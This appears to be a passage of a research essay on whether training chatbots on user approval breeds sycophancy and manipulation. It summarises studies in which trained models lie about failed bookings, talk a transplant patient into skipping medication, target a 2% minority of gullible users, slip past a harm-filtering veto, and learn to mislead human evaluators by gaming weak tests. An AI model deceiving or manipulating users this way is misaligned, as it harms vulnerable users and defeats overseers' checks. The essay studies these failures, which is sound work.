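Meta's heart experiment doesn't show a feedback loop. Meta measured reactions to three models but didn't test whether using them changed anyone. It also reported only one round of training, so no classifier was trained on hearts given to the bubblier assistant. To look for a change in users, Meta could run the test for several months, then give everyone the same model and compare the groups. If people who had used the bubblier version now left hearts on different kinds of replies from everyone else, the assistant would have shifted their tastes.

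Meta has repeatedly retrained the model behind another product, the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of this model. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta trained new versions on recent conversations with users and tested each version for a week on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the product and 19.4% in how much active users used it.

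The developers tried predicting hearts, thumbs-ups and whether a user would send another message within ten minutes, but decided these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. This resembles the cause of Meta AI's goodbyes. Users also seldom rewarded clarifying questions, so the signal favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. Some classifiers had learned to recognise the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play, instead of the quality of the reply.

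The main reward came from trained annotators. Predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversation only helped choose which replies the next model would imitate. That limits how strongly training can optimize for user signals, but the product remained heavily exposed to its users because the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were and the live tests also measured engagement.

The cycle could also carry habits forward without rewarding them. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not earn reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The developers attribute this to the conversation histories in the training prompts, because language models copy the style of earlier turns. When those histories come from users' chats with the previous model, the new model can pick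 up its habits. Meta still had a commercial reason to use these chats, because in a live test, training on prompts from the latest model's conversations produced 10.6% more use among active users than training on older prompts.

None of this shows that the characters changed what people wanted. Engagement grew over the nine months after launch, but the developers say model updates were not the only cause.

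Meta AI now runs on Muse Spark, a reasoning model from a newer family. In April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* attributed sycophancy partly to RLHF. Its explanation mentions human reviewers but doesn't say whether users' hearts are among Muse's rewards. On Meta's own test, which used conversations chosen or written to provoke sycophancy, the model gave in inappropriately 62.9% of the time in its fast mode and 57.9% in its reasoning mode. With the finished product's system prompt and other safeguards, the rate was 50.1%. More reasoning also slightly lowered the rate for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but slightly raised it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test included flawed plans and emotionally charged situations, so it is closer to personal advice than the multiple-choice questions that researchers gave OLMo and Tülu.

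Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) says months of "broad adoption" of its coding tool and developer interface helped make the newest version easier to use. Like OpenAI's references to user feedback, this statement doesn't necessarily mean that Meta used users' reactions as a training reward.

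## Simulated users: what a model learns when approval is the whole reward

The averages in Meta's live test could hide harm to a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for that kind of harm in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users so they could choose which ones were susceptible. They rewarded a model only for user approval. The model learned to lie and to encourage addictions, and when only 2% of users rewarded this behavior, it learned to target them.

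### Repeated training on simulated ratings

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and placed it in four settings:

- **Therapy talk:** a user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling, drug use or theft.
- **Booking help:** a user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool returns an error that only the model can see.
- **Advice on actions:** a user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication.
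- **Political questions:** a user's wording gives away an opinion.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Out of every 160 conversations, the researchers treated the ten highest-rated as thumbs-ups and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-downs. They trained the model on these with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method related to DPO that needs good and bad examples but not pairs of replies to the same prompt. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings levelled off.

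The simulated users' reactions shaped each new model, but their tastes stayed the same from round to round. Williams and colleagues therefore call the result "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes in people. The experiment can show what a model learns from susceptible raters, but not whether a model makes its raters more susceptible over time.

### What the model learned

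In the first runs, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. The starting model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asks whether she could sell medicine from her pharmacy to pay for more tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever and tells her how to avoid being noticed. In political conversations, the model often agreed with users even before training, and training extended this to the most extreme views.

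Users who asked for a booking tended to give low ratings when the model told them about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user really wanted to go, or to carry on as if nothing had failed.

The advice setting comes closest to the example of Bob, whose later ratings depended on what the system had already done to him. A transplant patient asks whether he can skip a dose of the drug that stops his body rejecting the organ. The model encourages him to skip it, he does and feels wonderful, and he rates the rest of the conversation highly. The researchers had built the simulation so that risky choices felt good afterwards, and the model learned to leave out the dangers so that more users would make those choices. These conversations were only a couple of replies long. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training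 became unstable and the model was not noticeably more harmful, so the experiment provides little evidence about influence over months.

Some of this behaviour spread between settings. A model trained only on advice about actions also lied consistently about bookings. This is direct evidence that the effects of training on approval can spread beyond conversations that no program can check.

### Singling out 2% of users

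Real users would not all reward encouragement to gamble. In a second set of runs, on therapy talk, Williams and colleagues made most users prefer kind but honest replies, while a susceptible minority rewarded validation. The model could see notes about each user in a memory section, which described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

When 2% of users were susceptible, the model behaved properly towards nearly everyone and harmfully towards that 2%. The researchers illustrated this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant worker who has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. When the notes describe him as independent, the model praises his courage and offers to explore the causes of his anger. When they describe him as gullible, it tells him that his staff and family are weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

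Training can favour harmful replies even when only a small minority of users rate them highly. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful reply raises their ratings by 4 points but lowers everyone else's by 4. A model that gives harmful replies to everyone lowers the average rating by 3.84 points, while a model that gives them only to the susceptible users raises it by 0.08. Training therefore favours the second model, and anyone watching the average would see a slight improvement.

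However, the model has to be able to recognise the susceptible minority. With these numbers, a harmful reply earns more reward on average only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. When half of all users are susceptible, a weak hint is enough. When 2% are, the hint has to be 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. A note that calls someone gullible may be a strong enough hint, but an ordinary opening message probably isn't.

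The follow-up experiments tested less obvious cues, and in all of them half the users were susceptible. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red or blue, and the model learned to target the users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with "gullible", perhaps because that word made the safety-trained model more careful. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to infer from the conversation whether the user was susceptible. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

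If those two rates held when 2% of users were susceptible, most victims would be people who had never rewarded the behaviour. Out of 10,000 users, about 150 susceptible people and 1,960 others would get harmful replies. The researchers expect the rates to depend on the mix, though, because when susceptible users are rare, a model that is unsure who is susceptible earns more reward by behaving well. In the version of the paper presented at the ICLR conference, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) are accordingly more careful, saying that the incentive to target people depends partly on how easy they are to identify.

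*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the number of susceptible users may matter more than their share of all users. The rate of harm towards susceptible users hardly changed as their share fell. Similarly, a model can learn about Paris from a small fraction of its training text, as long as that fraction contains enough text. On a product the size of ChatGPT, even a tiny share of users is a large number of people, though the training data would include feedback only from those who press a feedback button.

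### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on the therapy models, and higher scores are worse on all three. The first measures how much a user's stated opinion shifts the model's accuracy on quiz questions. The second measures how much that opinion shifts the model's feedback on a poem or argument, and the third measures how readily the model writes toxic text.

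| Model | Sycophancy on answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trained with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that targeted 2% of its users scored slightly better on these tests than the original model. The test questions didn't include notes about the user, so the model had no cue to change its behaviour. When a reader on LessWrong suggested adding such notes, one of the researchers guessed that the scores would be much worse, but expected that periodic tests on users' memories would still miss some of the harm. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI added after the GPT-4o rollback would have the same problem if they left out users' memories.

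### Remedies that helped and remedies that backfired

The researchers first added existing safety data, in which people or models had marked safer responses as better, to the training data. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations. But it improved the test scores (see the last row of the table), so a developer who relied on those tests would think the problem was gone.

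A veto worked better, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reading the conversations chosen for training and removing those it judged harmful. The researchers tried giving the model a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples in training. These versions often reduced harm, but none was clearly best.

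In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about success once the veto was added, but it learned to talk people out of booking. One user wants a weekend pass to a film festival and wonders whether reading subtitles will be tiring. After the tool fails, the model agrees that subtitles can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the error. If the model had claimed to book the pass, she would eventually have discovered the lie, but she may never find out why it changed her mind. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiment, Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after a developer removes one form of manipulation.

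The veto failed for different reasons in different settings. For bookings and advice, GPT-4o-mini often missed subtle nudging, although the researchers had told it that the user couldn't see the tool's responses and that hiding an error was deception. For therapy talk and politics, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model being trained still learned to produce them. The LessWrong summary suggests that this model extrapolated. If slightly indulgent replies consistently earn more reward than slightly firmer ones in the conversations that pass the veto, training can lead the model to give replies more indulgent than any that were rewarded.

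Letting the trained model reason before it replied almost never stopped the harm either. Its written reasoning usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user. When told that thousands of doctors were certain a user would die if he took methamphetamine, the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. There is evidence that reasoning models resist users' objections better, but it may not apply to a model whose training has rewarded giving in. However, this model had 8 billion parameters and had not practised reasoning during this training, so a model trained heavily on checkable problems might do better.

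### Where a program could have checked

Williams and colleagues did not train with a checkable reward, so we have to infer its likely effect from how the four settings work. Only the booking setting has a record that settles whether the model told the truth.

A useful check here has to compare what the model tells the user with the tool's log. Checking only whether the booking succeeded would give every reply the same score, because the tool always fails, and the model would learn nothing from it. As an invented example, suppose the three kinds of reply get the ratings below and failing the check subtracts 10 points.

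| Reply | Rating alone | Check penalises false claims | Check penalises hiding the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the booking succeeded | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| Talks the user out of booking | 7 | 7 | −3 |
| Reports the error | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A check for false claims stops the model from lying but makes nudging the best reply, which is roughly what happened with the veto. Honesty becomes the best reply only if the check also requires the model to report the error. It would be hard for a simple program to recognise every way of reporting an error in free text, but a developer could make the assistant fill in a status field that the program compares with the log. Carroll points out in his talk that every user in this setting can be deceived because none of them can verify the result at the time. The app could remove that weakness without changing the reward by showing users the log, including the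 error.

The other settings have nothing like a booking log. Some facts in the advice conversations are checkable, such as whether missed doses can lead to organ rejection, but the model learned to leave such facts out, and a check for false statements would not catch the omission. A developer could require every reply to mention the main risks and have a model grader enforce this. That standard would be fixed, but it would still depend on someone's judgement about what a good adviser says. In the therapy and politics conversations, the problem is mostly encouragement and agreement, which can be harmful without including a false statement.

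It seems unlikely that the same quantity of maths or coding problems would have reduced the harm more than the safety data did. Examples of safe behaviour are much closer to therapy conversations than equations are, yet they barely reduced the harm even when they outnumbered the user ratings three to one. The comparison isn't exact, because the safety data consisted of fixed examples, whereas RLVR scores a model's own attempts.

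### Real evaluators, weak checks and full checks

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied tasks in which every answer can be checked, and tested the trained models on real people. In the reading task, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote code for competition-style problems.

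The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

Thirty-five people judged the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. They earned more when they were right. None of their judgements went into training.

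| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The reading model learned to make up more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the code often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

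The programming result weakens the case for checkable rewards, because its reward was checkable. The check and the evaluators had the same weaknesses, so a model that learned to get past the check also got past the evaluators. A model can therefore learn to fool users by learning to cheat a test.

Wen and colleagues then trained the models on complete checks. They used the correct answer for the reading task and the full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, for programming. Correctness improved, and people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose far less. This is good evidence that a thorough check, where one exists, prevents most of the misleading behaviour. In the reading task, however, the reward did not depend on the model's arguments, which became so unconvincing that evaluators often marked themselves unsure. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had a similar problem, and a developer would be tempted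 to fix it by rewarding arguments that people like.

### Crude users, one objective and small models

Critics can object that Williams and colleagues built the result into their simulation. They told the simulated users in the therapy conversations what to reward, made the booking tool fail every time, and gave users a good experience after a bad decision. They accept that parts of this are unrealistic, but reply that only a few real people need to react this way, since the model can learn to find them. Their argument therefore depends on the 2% result, which is also the result that relies most on informative notes about each user.

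The Wen experiment addresses part of this objection, because its evaluators were real people trying to be accurate. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants would choose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. The review also cites a study of 10,101 people by Akbulut and colleagues, which found that how often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how successful it was. The harm rates in the simulations measure attempts, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, so they are a poor guide to how many real users would follow the advice.

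A more serious limitation is that approval was the only objective. Commercial developers also reward accuracy, helpfulness and safety. When Meta gave hearts a modest weight alongside other rewards, the main visible change was in tone. The simulations probably show how approval changes a model when little counteracts it, rather than how today's assistants behave. How well other rewards counteract approval depends on whether they apply to the same conversations, and in Meta's and DeepSeek's training they mostly did not.

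The researchers also repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour increased significantly at all three sizes. These models are all small by 2026 standards. A larger model might retain more of its safety training, but it might also be better at guessing which users are susceptible.

Annotators are harder to target than users because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. A developer could therefore hide stored memories about users from the model in any conversation that the developer later uses for training. This would not stop the model from exploiting weaknesses that everyone shares, such as being unable to see a tool's error. A long conversation can also reveal as much about a user as a memory section.

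### Experiments since 2024

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern when they trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. These audiences were judging sales pitches and posts, so the effect is not limited to a chatbot with a dependent user.

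Harm from user ratings can also reach everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines an attack in which people who can only rate a model's outputs use those ratings to plant false knowledge that then reaches other users. A test without personal notes might catch this more easily than targeting, if its questions covered the right subject.

Other researchers also use simulated users to train assistants. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) acknowledges that developers could use such rewards to make products addictive, but says its own method aims at long-term satisfaction. In *RLVER* (2025), a simulated user has an emotion score from 0 to 100, and the reward is the score at the end of the conversation divided by 100. The paper calls this reward "verifiable" because a fixed procedure produces it. The reward still measures how pleased a user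 would be and does not check whether the advice was right. Counting it as a checkable reward would understate how much a developer relies on approval.

*RLHS* (2025) has evaluators rate advice only after they see a simulation of what happens next. Across three consultancy tasks, and in experiments with people, this served users' real interests much better than immediate feedback did, while satisfaction stayed high. In the booking case, hindsight would expose the lie as soon as the user arrived and found no table. In the transplant patient's case, whether hindsight revealed the harm would depend on how far ahead the simulation ran, because he feels fine on the evening he skips the pill.

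The improvement in *RLHS* also carried over to tasks outside the training. Williams and colleagues saw dishonesty spread from advice to bookings, and honesty learned from checkable rewards on bookings might likewise spread to advice. A direct test would add a log check to the booking conversations, keep approval as the only reward in the other three settings, and see whether the model still encouraged the pharmacist.

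## What people reward: flattery experiments and ratings of Claude conversations

Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded harmful advice because the researchers had told them to. A user-feedback loop requires real people to approve of a model that has changed them. Two studies offer evidence on whether people do this. In one, researchers gave people an assistant that took their side in a personal conflict. In the other, Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and a separate sample that users had rated. Neither study trained a model on these reactions, so they can show that flattery influences people and that people like it, but not that these reactions made a later model more flattering.

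### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorse a user's past or planned actions. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong according to the forum's consensus, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models endorsed the user's action in 51% of the Reddit cases and 47% of the harmful ones. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the paper reports that the models' rate was 48% higher.

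The paper's headline figure is that models endorse users' actions 49% more often than people do. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because 49 is the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a rate 49% higher than the Reddit members' rate of zero would still be zero. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the requests for advice. These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which the median model gave to only 885 of the 3,027 requests. The researchers report that the pattern holds when they also count implicit endorsement.

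### What a single reply can change

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were, on a 7-point scale, among people who received the endorsing replies.

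| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The experiment with the human and AI labels was added after the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), which covered the other two experiments, with 1,604 participants, and rounded the headline figure to 50%. The live chat experiment is the closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than about one they have just read. The replies also affected what people wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with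 50% of those who had received an endorsing one.

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the endorsing assistant more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the endorsement must have caused both the change in judgement and the higher ratings. The averages don't show whether the people whose minds changed most also gave the highest ratings.

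The assistant's verdict affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, human-like style made no difference. The most visible result of training Meta AI on hearts was a more cheerful tone, and this experiment suggests that cheerfulness alone wouldn't make someone less likely to apologise, at least after one reply. A developer also can't remove the influence by making the assistant sound more neutral while it keeps telling users they were right.

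Scepticism didn't protect people from being influenced either. Participants rated a reply as less trustworthy and lower in quality when it was labelled as AI-written, but it influenced them just as much. Ratings are therefore an unreliable guide to how much a reply influences people.

### Flattery compared with neutral and frank answers

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as agreement. The 10% drop in the live chat may therefore have occurred because endorsement made people less willing to apologise, because criticism made them more willing, or both.

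In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral assistant, using a second model call to remove validating language from each reply. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering assistant didn't make participants blame the other person more, or see that person's perspective less well, than one with the neutral assistant. Cheng and colleagues asked about apologising instead, so the results can both be right. But they suggest that some of the difference in the earlier experiments came from the criticism.

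The approval could have a similar explanation, with people marking down a critical assistant more than they reward a flattering one. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to flatter mildly, and one to flatter heavily, while the fourth was given no instructions about its manner. About 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and about 200 others got feedback from one on emails they had written.

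Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the two flattering versions about the same as the unmodified model. If this holds more widely, choosing releases by user ratings would make it hard for a company to ship a franker assistant but would do little to make its assistants more flattering than they are now. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a modest preference for extra flattery.

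The unmodified model already flatters users a lot. On a set of questions about users' stated views, it agreed with the user 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the unmodified model 59.6% and the heavy flatterer 8.7%. Participants rated the unmodified model and the heavy flatterer alike, although discussing a four-day week or revising an email would rarely have exposed the difference. The version they used also didn't affect how often they changed their opinions, so flattery doesn't always change people's minds.

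Many people prefer a franker assistant when they can compare, but the flattering one was the most popular choice in an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. The 500 participants talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant without being told which was which. Asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering assistant, well above the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that its advice was objective. People who chose the flattering assistant were no more likely than the others to say they had picked the one with the most useful advice.

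Some users of real products also object. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyses online discussions of ChatGPT, quotes one person who found the flattery annoying and wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." Other users defended it, some by comparing it to what therapists do. These objections would restrain a feedback loop only if they outweighed the approval. If a company released whichever assistant most people chose in Ibrahim and colleagues' test, the 45% who didn't choose the flattering one would get it too.

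### Does the approval last?

Ratings given after one conversation may overstate how much people like flattery once they are used to it. In the longest test of flattery itself, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, many of them unwise, such as neglecting sleep.

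Throughout the three weeks, people rated the flattering assistant as more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one, and said they were more likely to act on its advice. Most ratings stayed flat or slipped a little, but people felt more understood as they kept using either assistant, and this feeling grew faster with the flattering one. The assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it wasn't getting to know people better. The same users were reacting more warmly to the same behaviour, which is one of the changes a feedback loop would need.

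People with the flattering assistant were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale. They were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family. Both effects are small, and participants spent no less time with other people. The greater willingness to consult the assistant appeared early and then held steady, so it did not appear to accelerate over the three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test whether people who had used the flattering assistant would then rate a frank one more harshly, the change that would matter most for training.

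Warmth, unlike flattery, lost some of its appeal over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an assistant every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions were warm and sought a relationship with the user, through humour, claimed feelings and personal interest, while others were cold and formal. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions more helpful.

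Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically train on overestimate how much people will approve of this behaviour later. Experienced users would therefore reward warmth less than newcomers would, so a feedback loop based on their ratings should be weaker.

But participants grew more attached to the assistant over the month even as they enjoyed it less. They came to report more sadness when their conversations ended, and the increase was steeper with the relationship-seeking versions. The rise came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the assistant. Kirk and colleagues compare this to wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. A company that tracks whether people come back, as OpenAI does, could keep selecting for warmth after its users had begun to enjoy it less.

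### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The experiments used assistants that researchers had built to flatter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with Claude. Its first author, Mrinank Sharma, also led the 2023 study that attributed sycophancy to human preferences. The 2026 paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

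Someone's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. For instance, an assistant that confirms a delusion has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The potential is also severe when a user says she trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance, because she could adopt judgements that aren't hers, or when a user hands over many decisions, because she could end up acting against her values.

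The researchers had Claude models classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. The classifications are rough because, although more than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, the scale has only four levels. A person could rate a conversation as moderate that the model labelled "severe".

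In most of the distorted-belief cases, the assistant validated something the user already believed. Users often invited this by asking "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" and rarely pushed back on the reply. Anthropic argues that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough, because people also let the assistant make judgements for them when it isn't flattering them.

### Where automatic checks run out

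Severe and moderate cases clustered in personal subjects. The table uses the figures from Anthropic's chart, which are slightly higher for the riskiest subjects than those in the paper's text. A conversation can count under several subjects. The last column is a rough assessment that doesn't come from Anthropic.

| Subject | Moderate or severe potential | Share of conversations | Can a program check the answer? |
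|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Near 0% | 40% | Often, by running tests |
| Science and technology | Under 1% | 17% | Sometimes |
| Creative arts | Under 1% | 14% | Rarely |
| Business and finance | 1.2% | 26% | Calculations, but not most decisions |
| Legal and government | 3% | Under 8% | Some facts, as in exam questions |
| Healthcare and wellness | 5.6% | Under 8% | Some facts, as in exam questions |
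| Society and culture | 6.2% | Under 8% | Rarely |
| Relationships and lifestyle | 9.5% | Under 8% | Almost never |

The subject with the best automatic checks had the lowest rate, and the subject with almost none had the highest. This fits the pessimistic view that the danger is concentrated in subjects where checkable rewards can't be used. An initial filter that discarded purely technical conversations before the detailed classification could account for part of the gap. But the filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem, so it probably explains little of the difference.

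Conversations about creative arts had a rate below 1%, even though no program can tell whether a poem is good. The lack of a check leaves room for a model to influence people, but the risk seems to depend more on how much the user personally has at stake. The low rate in software therefore isn't evidence that RLVR made Claude safer there. People fixing a program seldom ask whether their romantic partner is manipulative, so the rate would probably be low however Anthropic had trained the model.

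### Thumbs-ups and regrets

To find out how users felt about these conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher proportion of thumbs-ups than rated conversations overall. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions, and across subjects.

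People who press a rating button may not be typical users, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker reply. Cheng and colleagues made that comparison through random assignment, but only with paid participants. Together, the two studies make a reasonably strong case that, on personal questions, people tend to approve more of replies that influence them more, and that training directly on such ratings would reward that influence.

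Ratings were lower when a conversation showed signs that the user had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. Some users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations like these were rated well below average, which suggests that later feedback could correct feedback collected too early.

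The method partly explains that reversal, because the classifier often relied on signs of regret to count a case. Someone who sent the message and was happy with the result would usually not appear in this group. People often follow such advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants reported acting on an assistant's advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation, and another in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice that came with poor reasons. It is unknown how many people later regret following such advice.

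There was no such reversal when users' beliefs were distorted. Users who seemed to have accepted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still gave more thumbs-ups than average, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Asking people to rate advice after they have seen its consequences, as in *RLHS*, might therefore lead to low ratings for advice that resulted in a disastrous message to a former partner, but not for a conversation that convinced someone of a conspiracy theory. That person would resemble Carroll and colleagues' Bob, whose later ratings were sincere.

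Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations during the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A feedback loop could explain this, but so could other changes. Users may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Users may also have had fewer ordinary failures to report as models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. The rate also rose within riskier subjects, so a shift towards those subjects isn't the whole explanation. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to a single cause. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next.

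### What a preference model rewards

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can reach a model indirectly, since developers often train on the scores of a preference model, also called a reward model. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering the user, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the replies that the preference model scored highest.

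The rate of disempowering replies changed little when replies were selected more strongly for a high score. The preference model thus didn't favour these replies the way users' thumbs-ups did, which supports the idea that a developer can train on preferences without teaching the assistant everything users reward. However, the prompts were artificial, and the Claude model that labelled the replies sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference. Sharma and colleagues caution that the true effect may therefore be smaller than they measured.

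A neutral preference model also offers little protection. Claude had written acceptable alternatives to many of the disempowering replies, but the preference model did not always prefer them. If a developer added a reward for thumbs-ups to a preference model like this one, the model's scores would not reliably counteract that reward on personal questions, and those questions have no answer key that could do so.

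## OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality and persona rewards that users do not give

A developer can give an assistant a personality without training on users' ratings, by describing the personality and having a language model score how well each reply fits the description. But the reward might change the assistant's behaviour in other settings, and the grader might score agreeable answers as highly as users do. OpenAI ran into the first problem in late 2025, when a reward for one optional ChatGPT personality caused its models to start talking about goblins.

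### From one personality to the rest of ChatGPT

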